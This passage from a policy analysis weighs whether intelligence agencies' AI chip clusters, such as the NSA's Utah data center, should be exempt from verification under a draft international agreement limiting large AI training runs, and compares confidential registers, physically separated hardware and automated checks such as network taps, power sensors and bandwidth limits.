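| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 38 |
| 52,000 | 5.4 hours | 400 |
| 290,000 | 1 hour | 2,200 |

These times are optimistic, because it is harder to keep 52,000 chips busy than 16. But even at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, the Utah-sized site would cross the limit in just over two days. At the assumed efficiency, it could do the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) in 16 hours. Scher and colleagues describe that model as close to the state of the art in August 2025.

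Capping the size of exempt clusters would not help much. To make the prohibited run take at least a year, the cap could be no higher than 32 H100-equivalents. Several small exempt clusters could also work together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places might jointly carry out a large training run. They want verification to slow a prohibited run, for example by a factor of at least 100. Exempting one site like Utah would work against that goal, because it would leave unmonitored a cluster more than 3,000 times the size the draft allows.

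An exemption might also eventually cover more chips than the agency has now. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model could put the project under its intelligence service, or have the service lease a commercial data hall. The other side could not challenge the claim that this was intelligence work without learning what the exemption was meant to hide. Whistleblowers would be less help than elsewhere, because an American who exposed the project could face prosecution under section 798.

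An exemption might not keep the agency's total number of chips secret. Under Article VI of the draft, monitors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared cluster. If intelligence clusters were exempt but production was not, the monitors could count the chips that left the tracked supply and never appeared in the register. They would know roughly how many chips the agency had bought, though not where it put them. To hide the number, a state would need a second exemption for its purchases, which would leave other members unable to tell an intelligence purchase from smuggling.

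### Objections to this calculation

The table is based on the assumption that exempt chips can train AI, but some codebreaking machines cannot. A chip built only to try keys would be useless for training a language model. This is a good reason to exempt hardware by type, whoever owns it, and inspectors might be able to apply such a rule by looking at the chips. Scher and colleagues observe that today's AI chips stand out for their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, neither of which a key-search chip needs. Machines for the linear algebra stage of factoring would be harder to classify, because they need plenty of memory. The argument would not justify exempting an agency's GPUs, which can train a model as well as anyone's and which the agency may now want for AI systems that look for weaknesses in ciphers.

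A more serious objection is that a major power may refuse to join without an exemption. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a state that finds openness too dangerous makes no deal. An agreement that covered every company but exempted intelligence agencies would still restrain the companies, which have most of the chips, and might buy time. Its value would depend on the limit. If the ban began at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>24</sup>, the Utah-sized site would need seven and a half months to reach it, which would give other governments time to notice. The 290,000 chips in the bottom row would still need only 40 days. Under the draft's actual limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, an exemption for GPUs would let either side carry out a banned computation in an afternoon.

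Agencies could also argue that they are needed to verify the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence, including signals intelligence, as one of six ways to detect violations. If a declaration led the NSA to lose a source in China, it might therefore make Chinese compliance harder to verify. Earlier treaties protected this kind of work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, all in bilateral treaties. But a promise not to interfere with a satellite does not entitle its owner to leave the computers that process its pictures off an inventory, and an agency can still use chips that have been counted.

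An exemption for the NSA's clusters would also cover those of China's intelligence services, and the United States would give up a count that it cannot easily get any other way. On Epoch AI's highest estimate, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 would fill about 30 sites the size of the NSA's Utah data center. A Chinese agency could put some of them in exempt buildings without declaring them.

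The United States might gain more from the exchange than it gave away. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials during the Cold War favored cooperative monitoring because they believed their country's openness put it at a disadvantage against the more closed Soviet Union. A similar imbalance may exist now. The public defense budget lists the technical load of the NSA's Utah site. If China publishes less about its own sites, it would learn less from the Utah site's entry than Washington would learn from a Chinese agency's entry.

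Reciprocity has limits. Learning where a Chinese cluster is does not restore an American source that China has shut off, and if the NSA currently intercepts more than its rivals do, it has more to lose. Allies such as Britain would have no reciprocal right. The argument from reciprocity is therefore strongest for Washington and Beijing, and for facts such as the number of GPUs, whose disclosure would do little harm to either.

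### Confidential exchange

States could keep the register secret from everyone except each other, as the parties to START I did with their site data. This would protect an agency from journalists, amateur hackers and countries outside the agreement. It would offer little protection from China, because the declaration is meant to inform China, the same rival that would use an address or a chip count against the agency.

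The arrangement suited missile silos because each side could already find the other's silos from space. The same is true of the NSA's data center in Utah, but not of an unknown cluster in a rented hall.

An independent inspectorate could help more. Coe and Vaynman write that a third party can, in principle, remove the trade-off altogether if it sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. The draft agreement gives this up by requiring the technical body to pass everything to the United States and China unfiltered. Deleting that requirement for sensitive sites would protect an agency more than any secrecy marking on the register.

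The two powers might not accept the change, since each would have to trust an organisation instead of its own analysts. In the database of 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, agreements between two states relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. A rival might also infiltrate the inspectorate, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq, but stealing a register is slower and less certain than receiving it every 90 days.

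### Separating the machines

An agency could also keep its AI chips and its codebreaking machines in different buildings. The draft already asks states to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, mainly to make verification easier, though the commentary says this is not strictly necessary. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors could then visit the AI building without walking past the codebreaking machines, and the agency could leave the codebreaking building out of the register if that building held no AI chips.

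Separation protects the hardware whose design is most revealing and keeps everything that could train a large model under monitoring. But the AI hall would also hold secrets, because the agency would use the chips there to read intercepted messages. The hall would therefore need much the same protection as the undeclared building. Separation is also expensive for an existing site, and hard for a small cluster that has to stay close to a cable. Someone would still have to confirm that the undeclared building contained no AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart warn that AI chips are easy to hide among other computers.

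### Automated checks

The last option is to use devices instead of human inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that both sides have vetted and that would copy the data passing between chips and test whether it matches the declared work. Sensors could measure a cluster's power use so that a verifier could estimate how much computing it had done. The analysis would run on a small cluster that both sides trust, so no foreign inspector would see the data. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but many of these devices do not exist yet. Until engineers have built and tested them, a determined state could probably evade this kind of inspection.

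A simpler check might suit an agency that uses AI to read intercepts but not to train large models. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, for example by giving 128 chips fast links to each other and only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the text that a model reads and writes, but not the far larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. Inspectors would have to check the cables and keep watching them, but would never need to see code or messages. The agency could still use the divided cluster to search for keys or sieve, but the slow links would make it bad at the linear algebra stage of breaking a large RSA key.

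Chips could also report their own position by measuring how long a signal takes to reach servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart note that this might reveal only a chip's general location, which would partly ease the concern about precise addresses. It would help little with a cluster in a small coastal town, where even the general location is secret. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that existing chips were probably too easy to tamper with and that secure ones would take at least two years to develop.

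Automated checks can also leak information. Daley notes that a series of harmless-looking reports may reveal an organisation's work patterns or the reliability of its machines, especially when an analyst combines them with satellite images and purchase records. A rival can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. The risk is greater for continuous readings of power and network traffic than for a list of chips updated quarterly. The register might therefore reveal less about an agency than the automated checks intended to spare it a human inspector.

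Daley proposes letting the agency verify what a device collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting a promise that inspectors will ignore the rest. He thinks nobody has yet shown that this can be done for large AI clusters against a hostile state. Clusters would still have to be declared even if the device were perfect, because inspectors cannot attach a sensor to a cluster they do not know about.
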